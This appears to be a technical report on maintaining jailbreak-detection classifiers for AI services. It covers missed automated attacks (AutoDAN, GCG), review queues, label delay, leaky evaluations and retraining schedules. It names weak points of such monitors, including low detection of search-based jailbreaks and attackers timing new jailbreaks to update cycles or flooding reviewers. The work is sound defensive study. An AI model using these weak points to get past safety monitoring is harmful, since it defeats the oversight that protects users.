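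The classifier did much worse on AutoDAN and GCG, two families of attack that were not in its training data. Both use a program to search for text that gets past a model's safeguards. The detection rates below cover only prompts that produced harmful answers.

| Attack family | Prompts tested | Produced harmful answers | Found by active monitoring | Found by the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
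| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 79% | 14% |

The 2,800 prompts came from 56 attack texts, each combined with 50 requests, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 2,800 independent prompts. Most of active monitoring's failures occurred at the separation step, because the language model had trouble isolating attack text that was partly nonsense. On the main data, about 57% of the classifier's misses had produced harmful answers, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those.

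The method's false positives are a serious problem, because a rate of 1% would fill the review queue with harmless requests. Piet and colleagues think the method may be unsuitable for retraining a classifier automatically, and suggest using it to show analysts possible new threats. The separation step could help, since reviewers can group flagged prompts by their reusable part and look at each part once.

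Active monitoring is also designed to exclude jailbreaks that work for only one request. This is reasonable for finding methods that many people share, but one such jailbreak is enough for a person seeking a single dangerous answer. Because the tests run on Mistral, the system can also miss an attack that works only on the operator's own model. Testing on that model would be more accurate but more expensive.

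### Spending a limited labelling budget

Reviewers can read only a tiny part of the traffic, so the operator has to choose which part. Uncertainty sampling picks the inputs whose scores are least certain. Labelling one of these usually improves the classifier more than labelling another example of a familiar attack. But the method can miss attacks when the classifier is confidently wrong, and at least 86% of the harmful AutoDAN and GCG prompts got past Piet and colleagues' detector.

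Uncertainty sampling also needs a reviewer who labels more accurately than the classifier. When Piet and colleagues kept only the most uncertain half of the data and let the classifier label it, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% they got without any retraining.

Clustering spreads reviews across more kinds of input. The operator groups inputs whose embeddings are close together, and reviewers label a few from each group. A group that didn't exist last week deserves attention even if the classifier gives all its members low scores. It makes sense to combine the two methods, using some reviews for uncertain inputs, some for new groups, and a fixed share for random audits so that the error estimates remain valid.

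Late labels can also cause redundant requests in active learning, where the system chooses which inputs people should label. Until a label arrives, the classifier remains just as unsure about similar inputs, so the system keeps requesting labels for them. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer, 2022) studies this problem. If reviewers receive 100 requests a day and return each label after three days, 300 requests are pending at any time, and they could all be versions of one prompt.

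Castellani and colleagues' solution is to guess the pending labels. For each one, the system takes a vote among the three most similar inputs that already have labels, and gives a neighbour's vote the weight

w = exp(−λ(tᵢ − tⱼ)²)

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the arrival times of the pending input and the neighbour, and λ controls how quickly older labels lose influence. The system updates the classifier with these guesses before deciding what to ask about next. Because the method doesn't need to know how long labels will take, it suits human reviewers, whose speed varies. It consistently beat the best earlier method, even when the researchers told the earlier one the true average delay.

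They also moved labelling effort to the period just after a change in the data. In a period of 1,000 inputs, the system requested labels at four times the normal rate for the first 143 and at half the normal rate for the other 857. The total number of labels was unchanged, but accuracy improved considerably. This works only if the system detects the change in time. Detectors that monitored the error rate on labelled inputs often reacted after the classifier had recovered, so the researchers used one that monitors only the inputs.

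The datasets were small streams of data such as handwritten digits and weather records, and the lowest budget was 5% of all inputs. On the imagined service, that would be 500,000 reviews a day. An AI company can't expect the same gains from reviewing a much smaller share, but avoiding duplicate requests takes almost no resources. Quadrupling reviews for a few days is harder because the company has to find extra reviewers.

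### When flags arrive faster than reviewers can read them

Suppose reviewers can handle 1,000 flags a day, 900 arrive on a normal day, and a popular new jailbreak adds 5,000 at once. Reviewers can clear only 100 extra flags a day, so the backlog lasts 50 days. If they work in order of arrival, a flag that comes in just after the surge waits 5 days, and the delay shrinks steadily after that. If they do the regular work first and use only the spare capacity for the surge, the last of the 5,000 flags waits 50 days.

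Grouping similar flags makes this much faster. Say 4,700 of the extra flags fall into 40 groups and the other 300 don't resemble any others. Reading ten from each group and all 300 ungrouped flags takes 700 reviews, or seven days of spare capacity. If the company lets other work wait, the reviews take less than a day. The 300 are worth reading in full because a second, unrelated attack could be among them. An attacker might cause a surge on purpose to keep reviewers busy.

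Labelling a whole group from a few examples is risky when the group is mixed. Piet and colleagues selected 318 prompts containing phrases common in universal jailbreaks, such as "if you have understood", and then checked every one. Only 223, or 70%, were universal jailbreaks. If reviewers sampled five prompts from a group like that, all five would be universal jailbreaks 17% of the time, and the reviewers would wrongly give the whole group that label. With a sample of ten, the chance falls to 3%. When a sample is mixed, reviewers have to split the group or read all of it.

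### How far to trust the labels

When most flagged requests are harmless, even a low reviewer error rate makes many of the "attack" labels wrong. On the imagined service, the blocked requests include 990 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. If reviewers misjudge 5% of each, they label about 940 real attacks and 500 harmless requests as attacks, so more than a third of the "attacks" in the new training data are harmless. If a second reviewer checked everything the first labelled an attack, that share would fall to about 3%, but this would take 1,440 more reviews and lose about 47 more real attacks. This estimate assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, which they won't if both follow the same unclear instructions.

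Careful reviewers often disagree because they define a jailbreak differently. Piet and colleagues started with 2,674 distinct prompts that another dataset listed as jailbreaks, and kept only 938. Many of the others were role-plays that worked for a single purpose, or harmful questions with no jailbreak in them. The original dataset's creators had not designed it for training detectors. A company that buys or borrows labelled attacks should expect to check them against its own definition.

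Sometimes a prompt's text isn't enough to determine its label. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules for Fable 5 have four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The company says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Two reviewers who see only the prompt can reasonably disagree about that, and a third reviewer with the same information won't resolve the disagreement.

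Recording each prompt's category, rather than only "block" or "allow", makes labels easier to update when the rules change. For example, Anthropic expects to block high-risk dual-use requests until it has better ways of limiting access to trusted users. Once it does, an operator with stored categories can update thousands of labels by changing one rule instead of rereading the prompts. Each label also needs a date and the version of the rules behind it, because judgements can go out of date even when the rules stay the same. Anthropic's severity scale uses the example of Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but today it would get the lowest rating because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

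Language models can label far more examples than people can, and within seconds. Piet and colleagues compared six automated tools for judging whether an answer was harmful, and the best still wrongly flagged 1.14% of harmless answers. Automated mistakes also tend to repeat, because a model that misinterprets a technique is likely to mislabel every variant in the same way, and running it again may produce the same wrong answer.

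This makes language models better suited to sorting the queue than to assigning final labels, and people need to check a random sample of the models' labels, including those marked harmless. Suppose a model labels 10,000 flags a day and consistently mislabels one technique that accounts for 2% of them. A daily check of 200 labels would include about four of these mistakes, enough for an alert reviewer to notice the pattern within a day or two. If the technique accounts for only 0.1% of the flags, the same check would find about one mistake every five days, and the classifier may be retrained several times on wrong labels before anyone notices the pattern.

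## How delayed labels degrade a classifier and how to test for it

A label arrives some time after the input it describes. If attacks have changed in the meantime, training on that label may do little to help the classifier catch current ones, even if the label is correct.

### Kinds of label lag

For an input xₖ with label yₖ, Gomes and colleagues define the lag as

V(xₖ, yₖ) = T(yₖ) − T(xₖ)

where T is the time at which the input or the label became available. An input can't get its label before it arrives, so the lag is never negative. Beyond that it can behave in several ways:

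| Case | Lag | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | zero | red-team prompts, which come with labels |
| Fixed | the same for every input | a rule that counts a request as harmless if nobody reports it within 30 days |
| Random | varies from input to input | human review |
| Infinite | the label never arrives | traffic that nobody reviews |
| Partial | finite for some inputs, infinite for the rest | almost any live service |

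A live AI service gets some of its labels late and most of them never. Gomes and colleagues point out that research on partly labelled streams has mostly assumed that labels arrive immediately or not at all. Recent work hasn't filled this gap. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025) reviewed 58 studies of streams in which one input can have several labels, and they call label lag the least addressed of the field's six main problems.

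### How far behind the classifier is

In the worked example, a label takes 8 days to arrive, and training, testing and release take another 2.5 days. When a new version goes live, the newest input in its training data is therefore 10.5 days old, and most of the data is older. With weekly retraining, the next version replaces it seven days later, when that newest input is 17.5 days old.

Label lag harms a classifier only when the traffic changes, because otherwise old examples are as good as new ones. In the notation used earlier for drift, the classifier learns p(X, y) as it was at least one lag ago but has to classify traffic drawn from the current p(X, y). The harm depends on how much the distribution has changed in between. A lag of 8 days is short for jailbreaks that change over months but very long for a phishing attack that is over in a day.

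When lags are random, the newest training examples may also be atypical of recent inputs. If lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 8 days, reviewers have labelled 12% of inputs after one day, 58% after a week and 92% after 20 days. The classifier can then learn from some very recent inputs, but if reviewers deal with obvious attacks first, most of these examples are obvious attacks, and reviewers label the subtle ones a week or two later.

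### The same spam filters with and without delay

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, measured how delayed labels affect spam filters. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes a test of filters from nine groups. Each filter scored messages one at a time, in chronological order. Under immediate feedback, the filter received the correct label for each message before seeing the next. Under delayed feedback, it received the label only after a random number of further messages, averaging 500 to 1,000 depending on the collection, which corresponded to several days of mail.

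The error measure is the chance, in percent, that a random spam message gets a lower spam score than a random legitimate one. A perfect filter scores 0 and guessing scores 50. The results below are for four of the filters on three of the four collections.

| Filter | English, immediate | English, delayed | Chinese, immediate | Chinese, delayed | One user's mail, immediate | One user's mail, delayed |
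|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSBF-Lua | 0.054 | 0.167 | 0.004 | 0.067 | 0.036 | 0.065 |
| Tufts University | 0.060 | 0.204 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.069 | 0.145 |
| Jozef Stefan Institute | 0.061 | 0.246 | 0.008 | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Humboldt University | 0.131 | 0.142 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.118 | 0.136 |

The delay tripled the error of OSBF-Lua, the leading filter, on the English collection. On the Chinese collection, which was very easy, it raised a tiny error 19-fold. Across all filters and collections, the delay made the result worse in 119 of Cormack's 123 comparisons. The four exceptions came from two groups and all occurred on the same user's mail.

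The delay also changed the filters' ranking. With immediate labels, the Humboldt filter's error on the English collection was more than twice OSBF-Lua's. With delayed labels, its error was the lowest of any filter. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) mentions that the Humboldt team had trained its filter extensively beforehand, which probably made it less dependent on fresh labels. An operator whose labels arrive late could therefore choose the wrong classifier by testing with immediate labels.

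The English results don't measure the effect of spam changing over the years, because the organisers collected much of the spam in May 2006 and edited it to match the dates of the legitimate messages. The filters may instead have done worse because similar messages arrive in bursts, and a burst can end before its first label arrives.

### When the labels stop or cover only some users

In the following year's harsher test, labels could come late, never, or for only some recipients, as Cormack (2007) explains in *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*. In the "delayed" condition, filters got immediate labels for the first 10,000 of about 75,000 messages in a public collection and none after that. For one user's private mail, the labels stopped after 20,000 of about 162,000 messages.

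*The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference TREC 2007* (Voorhees and Buckland, 2008) reports the results. On the private mail, the best filter's error rose from 0.004 to 0.057, about 14 times as high. Error rose less on the public collection, from 0.008 to 0.021 for one filter from the University of Waterloo and from 0.020 to 0.022 for one from Fudan University.

The filters did much worse when they learned from only some recipients' mail but had to classify everyone's. The Waterloo filter's error rose to 0.109 and the Fudan filter's to 0.107. An AI company that relies on a few sources of labels, such as one large customer or one team of testers, may similarly end up with a classifier that is good at catching the attacks those sources see but poor at catching others. Choosing carefully which messages to label worked far better. A Tufts filter that requested labels for 1,000 messages reached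 an error of 0.014, close to the 0.010 it achieved when every message was labeled.

A filter that stops learning can fall behind one that gets fresh labels, either because its own error rises as the mail changes or because its error stays the same while the other filter improves. The second cause seems to have mattered more in 2007, because the filters showed little sign of getting worse after the labels stopped. However, the public collection covered only three months, and Piet and colleagues' fixed jailbreak detector did degrade within months. An operator can distinguish these causes by plotting each version's error over time instead of reporting one average.

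### More computing and unlabelled data

Two remedies are to train more on the labels that exist and to learn from recent inputs that have no labels yet. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested both on images, using about 25,000 GPU hours. At each step, the model classified a new batch of 64 or 128 images and then received the labels for the batch from d steps earlier. The baseline trained on each batch once its labels arrived, along with a random selection of older labelled images.

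Accuracy fell as the delay grew. The table gives the loss in percentage points compared with no delay.

| Task | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a photo was taken | 4.5 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Which landmark it shows | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Whether a school portrait shows a boy or a girl | 5 | 20.5 | 34 |

In the first two tasks, at least half the loss came from the first 10 steps of delay. On the photo task, cutting the delay from 100 steps to 50 would have recovered only about one point, while cutting it from 10 to zero would have recovered 4.5. One reason may be that images of the same place tend to arrive together, so a fresh label helps a lot in classifying the next few. Jailbreaks copied from a public post also arrive in bursts. If safety classifiers behave the same way, a company with very slow labelling may gain little from labelling modestly faster, and much more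 once labels arrive before a burst ends.

The school portraits date from 1930 to 2013, and the model relied heavily on hairstyles. When many young men began wearing long hair, every version of the model lost accuracy, and those with longer delays took longer to recover. The 34-point loss is an extreme case, though, because the delay of 100 steps was a third of the stream, or about 34 years, and the model could only guess until the first labels arrived.

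More compute didn't close the gap between models trained with delayed labels and those trained with immediate labels. On the photo task with a delay of 100 steps, up to eight times as many training updates per step made almost no difference. On the landmark task, extra updates helped, but the delayed model still performed worse than the one with immediate labels.

Botos and colleagues then tried 12 existing methods of learning from unlabelled images. Some trained the model on its own guesses, some learned general features of the images, and others adjusted the model to each new batch just before it made predictions. With the same amount of computing, these methods generally did no better than waiting for labels, apart from small gains on the school portraits. Learning general features takes about twice as much computing per update, but it did help when the researchers allowed the same number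 of updates rather than the same amount of computing. In one test on part of the photo data, accuracy was 9.6% with the unlabelled images and 7.5% without them. These methods may therefore be worth trying for a company that is short of labels but has computing to spare.

The researchers' own method, Importance Weighted Memory Sampling, uses the new images to decide which old ones to train on. It works in three steps:

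1. The model predicts a label for each new image.
2. It searches the stored images for ones with that true label and measures how similar their features are to the new image's.
3. It trains on a random selection of these, in which more similar images have a higher chance of being picked.

This adds almost no computation. On the landmark task, it recovered all of the loss at a delay of 10 steps and 87% at a delay of 100. At the same delays, it recovered 33% and 16% on the photo task and almost nothing on the school portraits.

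The method should help when something familiar becomes common again, such as a jailbreak from last year. It is unlikely to help with a new technique, because the stored data contains nothing like it. The method could also reinforce the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly predicts in the first step that a jailbreak is harmless, the method looks for similar harmless examples and trains on those.

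They also found that replacing the newest labelled batch with randomly chosen older images improved accuracy on the landmark data, and this finding is easier to apply. The newest labels were already out of date, and the model had been fitting them too closely.

### Fraud that a bank recognises within days

Labels for attacks and for harmless inputs can also arrive at different speeds. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which of about 6.5 million bank account numbers that customers had added as payees would be used for fraud within 30 days. About one in 1,000 was. The bank identified most fraudulent accounts within a few days, but it waited 30 days before labelling accounts with no identified fraud as genuine.

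The researchers compared an incremental model with a batch model. The incremental model updated as soon as each label arrived, so it could learn from a fraud within days. The batch model waited until it had a full month of labels, so it first used September's frauds in early November. The table gives average results for January to August 2022. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, which is higher when a model ranks frauds above genuine accounts. Random guessing would score about 0.1.

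| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best incremental model, updated with every label | 14.2 |
| Batch model, never retrained | 19.9 |
| Batch model, retrained monthly on the latest month | 19.2 |
| Batch model, retrained monthly on the latest three months | 23.4 |

The batch model retrained on three months of data beat the best incremental model in every month. Retraining each month on only the latest month's data did slightly worse than not retraining, because a month contained only about 500 frauds. Keeping three months of data raised the score by 22%. Old data can also help because old fraud methods return. In March, the model that had never been retrained beat all the others.

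Fast labels could still be useful. The incremental and batch models used different algorithms (an adaptive random forest and XGBoost, both built from many decision trees), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed. The incremental model also received its labels in a misleading order. If every fraud gets a label after 3 days and every genuine account after 30, all the labelled accounts from the most recent 27 days are frauds. A model that learns from each label as it arrives could mistake anything typical of recent accounts for a sign of fraud.

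If reviewers confirm attacks quickly but the company waits a month before labeling all other requests harmless, the most recent labeled data will contain only attacks. A safety classifier trained on this data can overestimate how likely new requests are to be attacks. One solution is to add recent harmless requests from a random audit. Another is to limit the weight of new attacks in training until the harmless labels for the same period arrive.

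Amekoe and colleagues also varied the delay on five artificial data streams, up to an average of 70,000 inputs. Longer delays slowed recovery after a change in the data, but had little effect when the change was small. The best batch model usually matched or beat the best incremental one at every delay. These tests provide little evidence about the far less regular delays of human review, because the researchers drew the delays from a Poisson distribution. With a mean of 70,000, its standard deviation is only about 265, so nearly every label was equally late.

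### How a random split leaks the future

Many evaluations shuffle all the data, train on 80% and test on the other 20%. The classifier therefore trains on attacks that nobody had seen when some of the test examples appeared.

Suppose a company collects 100 attacks a week for ten weeks. Each week, 60 use a technique that has been around from the start, and 40 use one that appears only that week. The classifier catches 95% of attacks that use a technique from its training data and 30% of the others.

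With a random split, about 32 of the 40 attacks using each new technique end up in the training data and 8 in the test data. The classifier has seen every technique, so its measured true-positive rate is 95%. If the company instead trains on the first eight weeks and tests on the last two, the classifier has seen only the old technique. Its true-positive rate is then 69%, because it catches 95% of the 60% of attacks that use the old technique and 30% of the 40% that use new ones. The random split therefore overstates the true-positive rate by 26 percentage points.

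*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury et al., 2019) measured this kind of error in Android malware detectors, using about 129,000 apps from three years. With random splits, two published detectors had F1 scores, which combine precision and the true-positive rate, of about 0.9 and 0.8. Training on the first year and testing on the next two lowered those scores to about 0.6 and 0.3, respectively.

Their rules for a fair test require the training data to predate the test data, the harmful and harmless examples to come from the same period, and the test set to contain a realistic share of harmful examples. If a company combines jailbreaks from 2026 with harmless conversations from 2023, a classifier can score well by recognising which year a prompt comes from. The TREC organisers knew of this problem in 2006. After editing the dates on the spam, they searched the messages for anything that would still give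 it away, and found a few edited headers with daylight saving time errors. In 2007 they used spam and legitimate mail that had reached the same server in the same months.

### Replaying the past

Even a split by date can leak if it ignores label lag. A prompt that arrived on 1 June and got its label on 9 June can't be in the training data of a classifier trained on 5 June. To avoid this, an operator can replay the stored traffic as it happened:

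1. For every input, record when it arrived, when its label arrived and which technique it used.
2. Put all inputs and labels into one sequence, ordered by time.
3. When an input comes up, score it with the version that would have been live at that moment, and save the score.
4. When a label comes up, add it to the available training data. At each scheduled run, train only on what is available by then.
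5. Wait for the usual training, testing and release time before switching to the new version.
6. At the end, compare the saved scores with the best labels now known.

If a reviewer later corrected a label, the replay should train on the original label until the correction date and use the corrected label for the final comparison.

Choosing the threshold and training settings by looking at the whole period can also leak information. Amekoe and colleagues chose their settings on the first three months of data, and Botos and colleagues on the first 10% of each stream. The language model on which the classifier is built can be another source of leakage. If it was trained in 2026, its training data may include public discussions of jailbreaks from 2025, which would make the results of a 2025 replay look too good. The operator can use an older base model for the replay or test only on attacks newer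 than the base model.

For a blocking classifier, only the first score counts, because the main model answers as soon as the request gets through. Gomes and colleagues also describe rescoring an input with newer versions while its label is pending. Rescoring can't undo a missed block, but it shows how soon a later version would have found the attack in stored traffic. They warn that thousands of old correct predictions in a running average can hide a recent series of errors, so weekly figures are more useful.

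Running the replay three times shows how much the lag reduces the classifier's performance. The first run uses the real label times, the second provides every label immediately, and the third provides no labels after the start. The difference in performance between the first two runs is the most that faster labelling could gain. The difference between the first and third is what the current retraining achieves. If the first difference is small and attacks still get through, the company probably needs better detection or a better classifier more than faster reviewers.

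Replaying stored traffic is likely to give results that are too optimistic. The labels depend on what the old classifier flagged, so attacks that nobody noticed count as harmless. The attackers were also responding to the old classifier, and would have behaved differently against the one under test. Fresh red-team attacks are a useful check on the results.

### Results by age of attack

An overall true-positive rate mixes attacks that the classifier has had months to learn with ones that appeared yesterday. It is more informative to group attacks by how long their technique had been in use. In the worked example, a technique less than 10.5 days old can't be in the live version's training data unless a red team found it early. After 17.5 days, labelled examples should have reached the classifier, and in between it depends on when the last training run took place. These imagined results are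 for two classifiers with the same false-positive rate:

| Age of the technique | Attacks | Caught by classifier A | Caught by classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10.5 days | 300 | 35% | 50% |
| 10.5 to 17.5 days | 200 | 65% | 75% |
| 17.5 to 60 days | 500 | 95% | 96% |
| Over 60 days | 1,000 | 99% | 92% |
| All | 2,000 | 85% | 85% |

Both classifiers catch 85% of attacks, but they need different improvements. Classifier A is weak against new techniques, and retraining it more often would help only with those in the second row. It can catch more of those in the first row only if it gets better at recognising unfamiliar attacks or if labels arrive sooner. Classifier B misses 80 attacks that use old techniques, while A misses 10, perhaps because B's engineers dropped the older training data. Putting some of that data back might be a simple fix.

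The number of techniques in each row matters as much as the number of attacks. If the 300 newest attacks use only four techniques, and 150 of them use the same one, the gap between 35% and 50% could depend on whether a classifier recognises that technique. The operator should then report how many of the four techniques each classifier catches reliably, and collect several more months of new techniques before choosing a classifier.

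## Choosing how often to retrain

A company with a supply of labelled attacks still has to decide when to train on them. It can retrain at a fixed interval, when a drift alarm fires, or each time somebody confirms a new attack.

### Schedules, alarms and confirmed attacks

Retraining at a fixed interval requires only a schedule and a budget, and the company can book reviewers, testers and computing time in advance. But attacks don't follow the schedule, and *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) points out that a run can come too early, costing money and disrupting users for little gain, or too late, after a stale model has already made many mistakes.

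A drift alarm starts a retraining run when the data seem to have changed. Many alarms monitor the classifier's error rate, which can't be measured without labels, so label lag delays them. If attacks change suddenly and labels take 8 days, such an alarm can't fire before day 8. If it also needs 30 labelled misses and reviewers find five a day, it fires on day 14. A classifier retrained weekly would usually have trained on the first of those labels by then.

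Sangfor has retrained on each confirmed threat since April 2026. Ming and colleagues report that its staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and preparing examples. Software then takes about 14 hours to produce training data, check it and train the new version. Ming and colleagues describe six updates in detail, two of which needed another 8 hours of corrective training. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand. The system closed 14 of the 15 threats that came up in two months. Staff took over the remaining one, an attack in a language for which the software wrote poor training examples.

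Those 16 to 24 hours start when a person confirms the threat, so the policy does nothing about an attack nobody has noticed. It can also require more runs than the company can test. Fifteen threats in two months is one every four days on average, and a company that needs 2 days to test each version would sometimes have to use one run for threats that arrive close together.

### A test of schedules against alarms

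Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining when an alarm fired, using two kinds of alarm. In the main test, a simple classifier processed 10,000 artificial examples, and the rule that determined the correct labels changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One alarm fired when the error rate over the last 200 examples exceeded 27%, slightly above its normal level of about 24%. The other, a standard method called ADWIN, fired when the error rate differed between two stretches of examples by more than chance would explain. The table gives the accuracy after the rule changed, in percent.

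| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Two patterns alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| No retraining | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The threshold alarm often reacted to noise. When training was quick, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none afterwards. Slower training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72% after a sudden change, because no run could start while another was in progress, which left some of the budget for after the change. During gradual change, the error rate rose too slowly to trigger ADWIN, which used only 30% of its budget. The alarms did better when two patterns alternated, but that difference could be due to chance.

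The fixed budget partly explains these results, since a company whose alarm wastes five retraining runs can usually pay for another. On the other hand, Dasari's alarms received every label immediately, which a safety classifier's alarm would not. Rare attacks are also a problem. In a dataset where 3.5% of payments were fraudulent, ADWIN used its whole retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings, and attacks on an AI service are much rarer than that.

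Schedules can also fail if a run takes longer than the interval between runs. When a run was due every 500 steps but training and release took 520, the system had to skip every second run and completed only about 10 of the 20 budgeted runs. An operator can avoid this by making the interval longer than the time needed for training and release.

Dasari also tested a classifier that updated itself slightly after every example. For that classifier, the choice of retraining policy made no practical difference, and never fully retraining worked as well as any schedule. This result depends on labels arriving immediately. In the bank fraud test by Amekoe and colleagues, where labels came late, the model that learned from each label as it arrived did worse than one retrained monthly on three months of data.

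### Alarms that need no labels

An alarm that monitors only the inputs avoids the label lag. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares the classifier's internal representation of a prompt with those of the safe and unsafe prompts in its training data. If the representation is unusually far from both groups, the system treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and updates the classifier.

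In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 ordinary prompts, the alarm caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. At that rate, a service with 10 million ordinary requests a day would get about 350,000 false alarms a day. Sangfor's own novelty alarm handles this by grouping similar unusual prompts and sending a group to staff only when it contains at least 30 prompts.

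Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats. Its alarm never fired for two of them, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation about physical harm, because the requests were worded like ordinary traffic, so the classifier never learned to block them. Its F1 score on territorial sovereignty misinformation was 19%, compared with 99% for Sangfor's retrained classifier.

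Either kind of alarm is therefore more useful for calling in a reviewer than for starting a training run. A sensible arrangement is to retrain on a fixed schedule and add extra runs for confirmed attacks that can't wait for the next scheduled one. Dasari suggests studying such combinations but did not test one.

### The cost of retraining and the cost of waiting

A simple model gives the best retraining interval. Let *c* be the cost of one retraining, *T* the interval in days and *L* the label lag. Staleness is the age of the newest labelled input in the live classifier's training data. Assume each extra day of staleness adds *a* dollars to the daily losses from missed attacks.

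Just after a retraining, staleness is L, because no newer labels exist. Just before the next one it is L + T, so the average is L + T/2. The average daily cost is therefore

C(T) = c/T + a(L + T/2)

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−c/T² + a/2 = 0, so T* = √(2c/a)

At that interval, the company spends as much on retraining as it loses by waiting between runs, and the two together come to √(2ac) a day. The lag adds another aL a day. No retraining schedule can remove that part of the cost, and L doesn't appear in the formula for the best interval.

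With c = 20,000 dollars, a = 1,000 dollars per day for each day of staleness and L = 10 days, the best interval is about 6.3 days:

| Retraining interval | Retraining, per day | Losses from waiting, per day | Losses from label lag, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $20,000 | $500 | $10,000 | $30,500 |
| 3 days | $6,667 | $1,500 | $10,000 | $18,167 |
| 6.3 days | $3,175 | $3,150 | $10,000 | $16,325 |
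| 7 days | $2,857 | $3,500 | $10,000 | $16,357 |
| 14 days | $1,429 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $18,429 |
| 30 days | $667 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $25,667 |

Weekly retraining costs only 32 dollars a day more than the optimum. In general, retraining at half or twice the best interval raises the costs that depend on the schedule by 25%, so rough estimates of c and a are good enough. Getting labels one day sooner would save 1,000 dollars a day, far more than this company could save by adjusting a weekly schedule. Days spent training, testing and releasing also make the data older, so a fuller calculation would add them to L.

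### When losses don't grow steadily

The lag drops out of the formula only because losses grow in a straight line. If f(s) is the daily loss at staleness s, the best interval satisfies

T·f(L + T) − ∫ f(s) ds = c

with the integral running from L to L + T. The table shows the result for three loss functions, again with c = 20,000 dollars. In all three, losses are between 6,000 and 10,000 dollars a day when the classifier is 10 days stale.

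| Label lag | Steady growth: 1,000s | Accelerating: 100s² | Levelling off: 10,000(1 − e^(−s/10)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 6.3 days | 4.9 days | 11.8 days |
| 10 days | 6.3 days | 4.0 days | 18.2 days |
| 20 days | 6.3 days | 3.0 days | never retrain |

Losses can accelerate when a new jailbreak is spreading, and slow labelling is then a reason to retrain more often. They can level off if attackers change techniques quickly and an old classifier's miss rate soon nears its maximum. In that case, with a 20-day lag, one retraining would save only about 13,500 dollars in total, less than it costs. The photo and landmark tests described earlier, where much of the damage came from the first few steps of delay, look more like this second case. A company with very slow labels may need to speed up labelling before retraining is worth paying for.

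The model also assumes that attackers ignore the schedule. If they notice that fixes go live every Tuesday, they can start using a new jailbreak on Tuesday evening and have nearly a week before the next update. Varying the day makes this harder but doesn't shorten the average wait for a fix.

The losses from missed attacks are also hard to estimate. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, acknowledges that cost models can't determine how often to retrain when people dispute the size of those losses. For attacks that could be catastrophic, a company may prefer to set a maximum exposure window and choose the cheapest schedule that meets it. In the worked example, the stages other than waiting take 10.5 days, so a 14-day limit would require retraining at least once every 3.5 days.

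### Estimating the costs

Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, treat each update as an investment. To measure its return, they keep the previous version running after the update, take the difference between the two versions' losses on the same new inputs, and divide it by the cost of the update.

An operator can estimate *a* the same way. If a version that is a week older misses 14 more attacks a day, each day of staleness adds two misses a day. At 500 dollars per miss, *a* is 1,000 dollars. The comparison has to wait for labels, but drift rates from past months are still useful for setting a schedule.

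Žliobaitė and colleagues count computing, labelling, data transfer and delayed predictions among the costs, but set labelling to zero in their analysis. For a safety classifier, labelling may be the largest expense, but it belongs in c only if retraining more often requires more labels. Reviewers who check traffic every day cost the same under any schedule, while the costs of testing each new version and dealing with customers it wrongly blocks rise with the number of versions.

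In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) add that staleness matters only for the kinds of input the model is asked about. If the price of small flats changes but an estate agent's customers ask only about mansions, retraining the price model gains little. One of their methods adds up the estimated losses from staleness since the last run and retrains when the total reaches a limit. When losses grow steadily, the model above suggests setting this limit at c, the cost of a run, because the total loss over the best interval, aT²/2, equals c.

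*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that forecasts how accurate the current model and possible replacements will be, then chooses whichever option is likely to cost less. The method had the lowest overall cost on six of seven datasets. On the electricity price dataset, someone who knew the future would have retrained 5.6 times on average when the retraining cost was low and never when it was high. The forecasting method retrained 2.5 times on average at the low cost and 0.1 times at the high cost. ADWIN, at its usual setting, retrained once in both cases because it ignores cost.

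They also give an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over H periods:

number of retrainings ≤ H − √(α/g)

Here α is the cost of a retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and g is the most that training one period later can change the error rate. With α = 0.5, g = 0.001 and 20 periods, the upper limit on the number of retrainings is below zero, so the company shouldn't retrain. But the limit is loose, and with the same α and g it would allow 29 retrainings over 52 periods.

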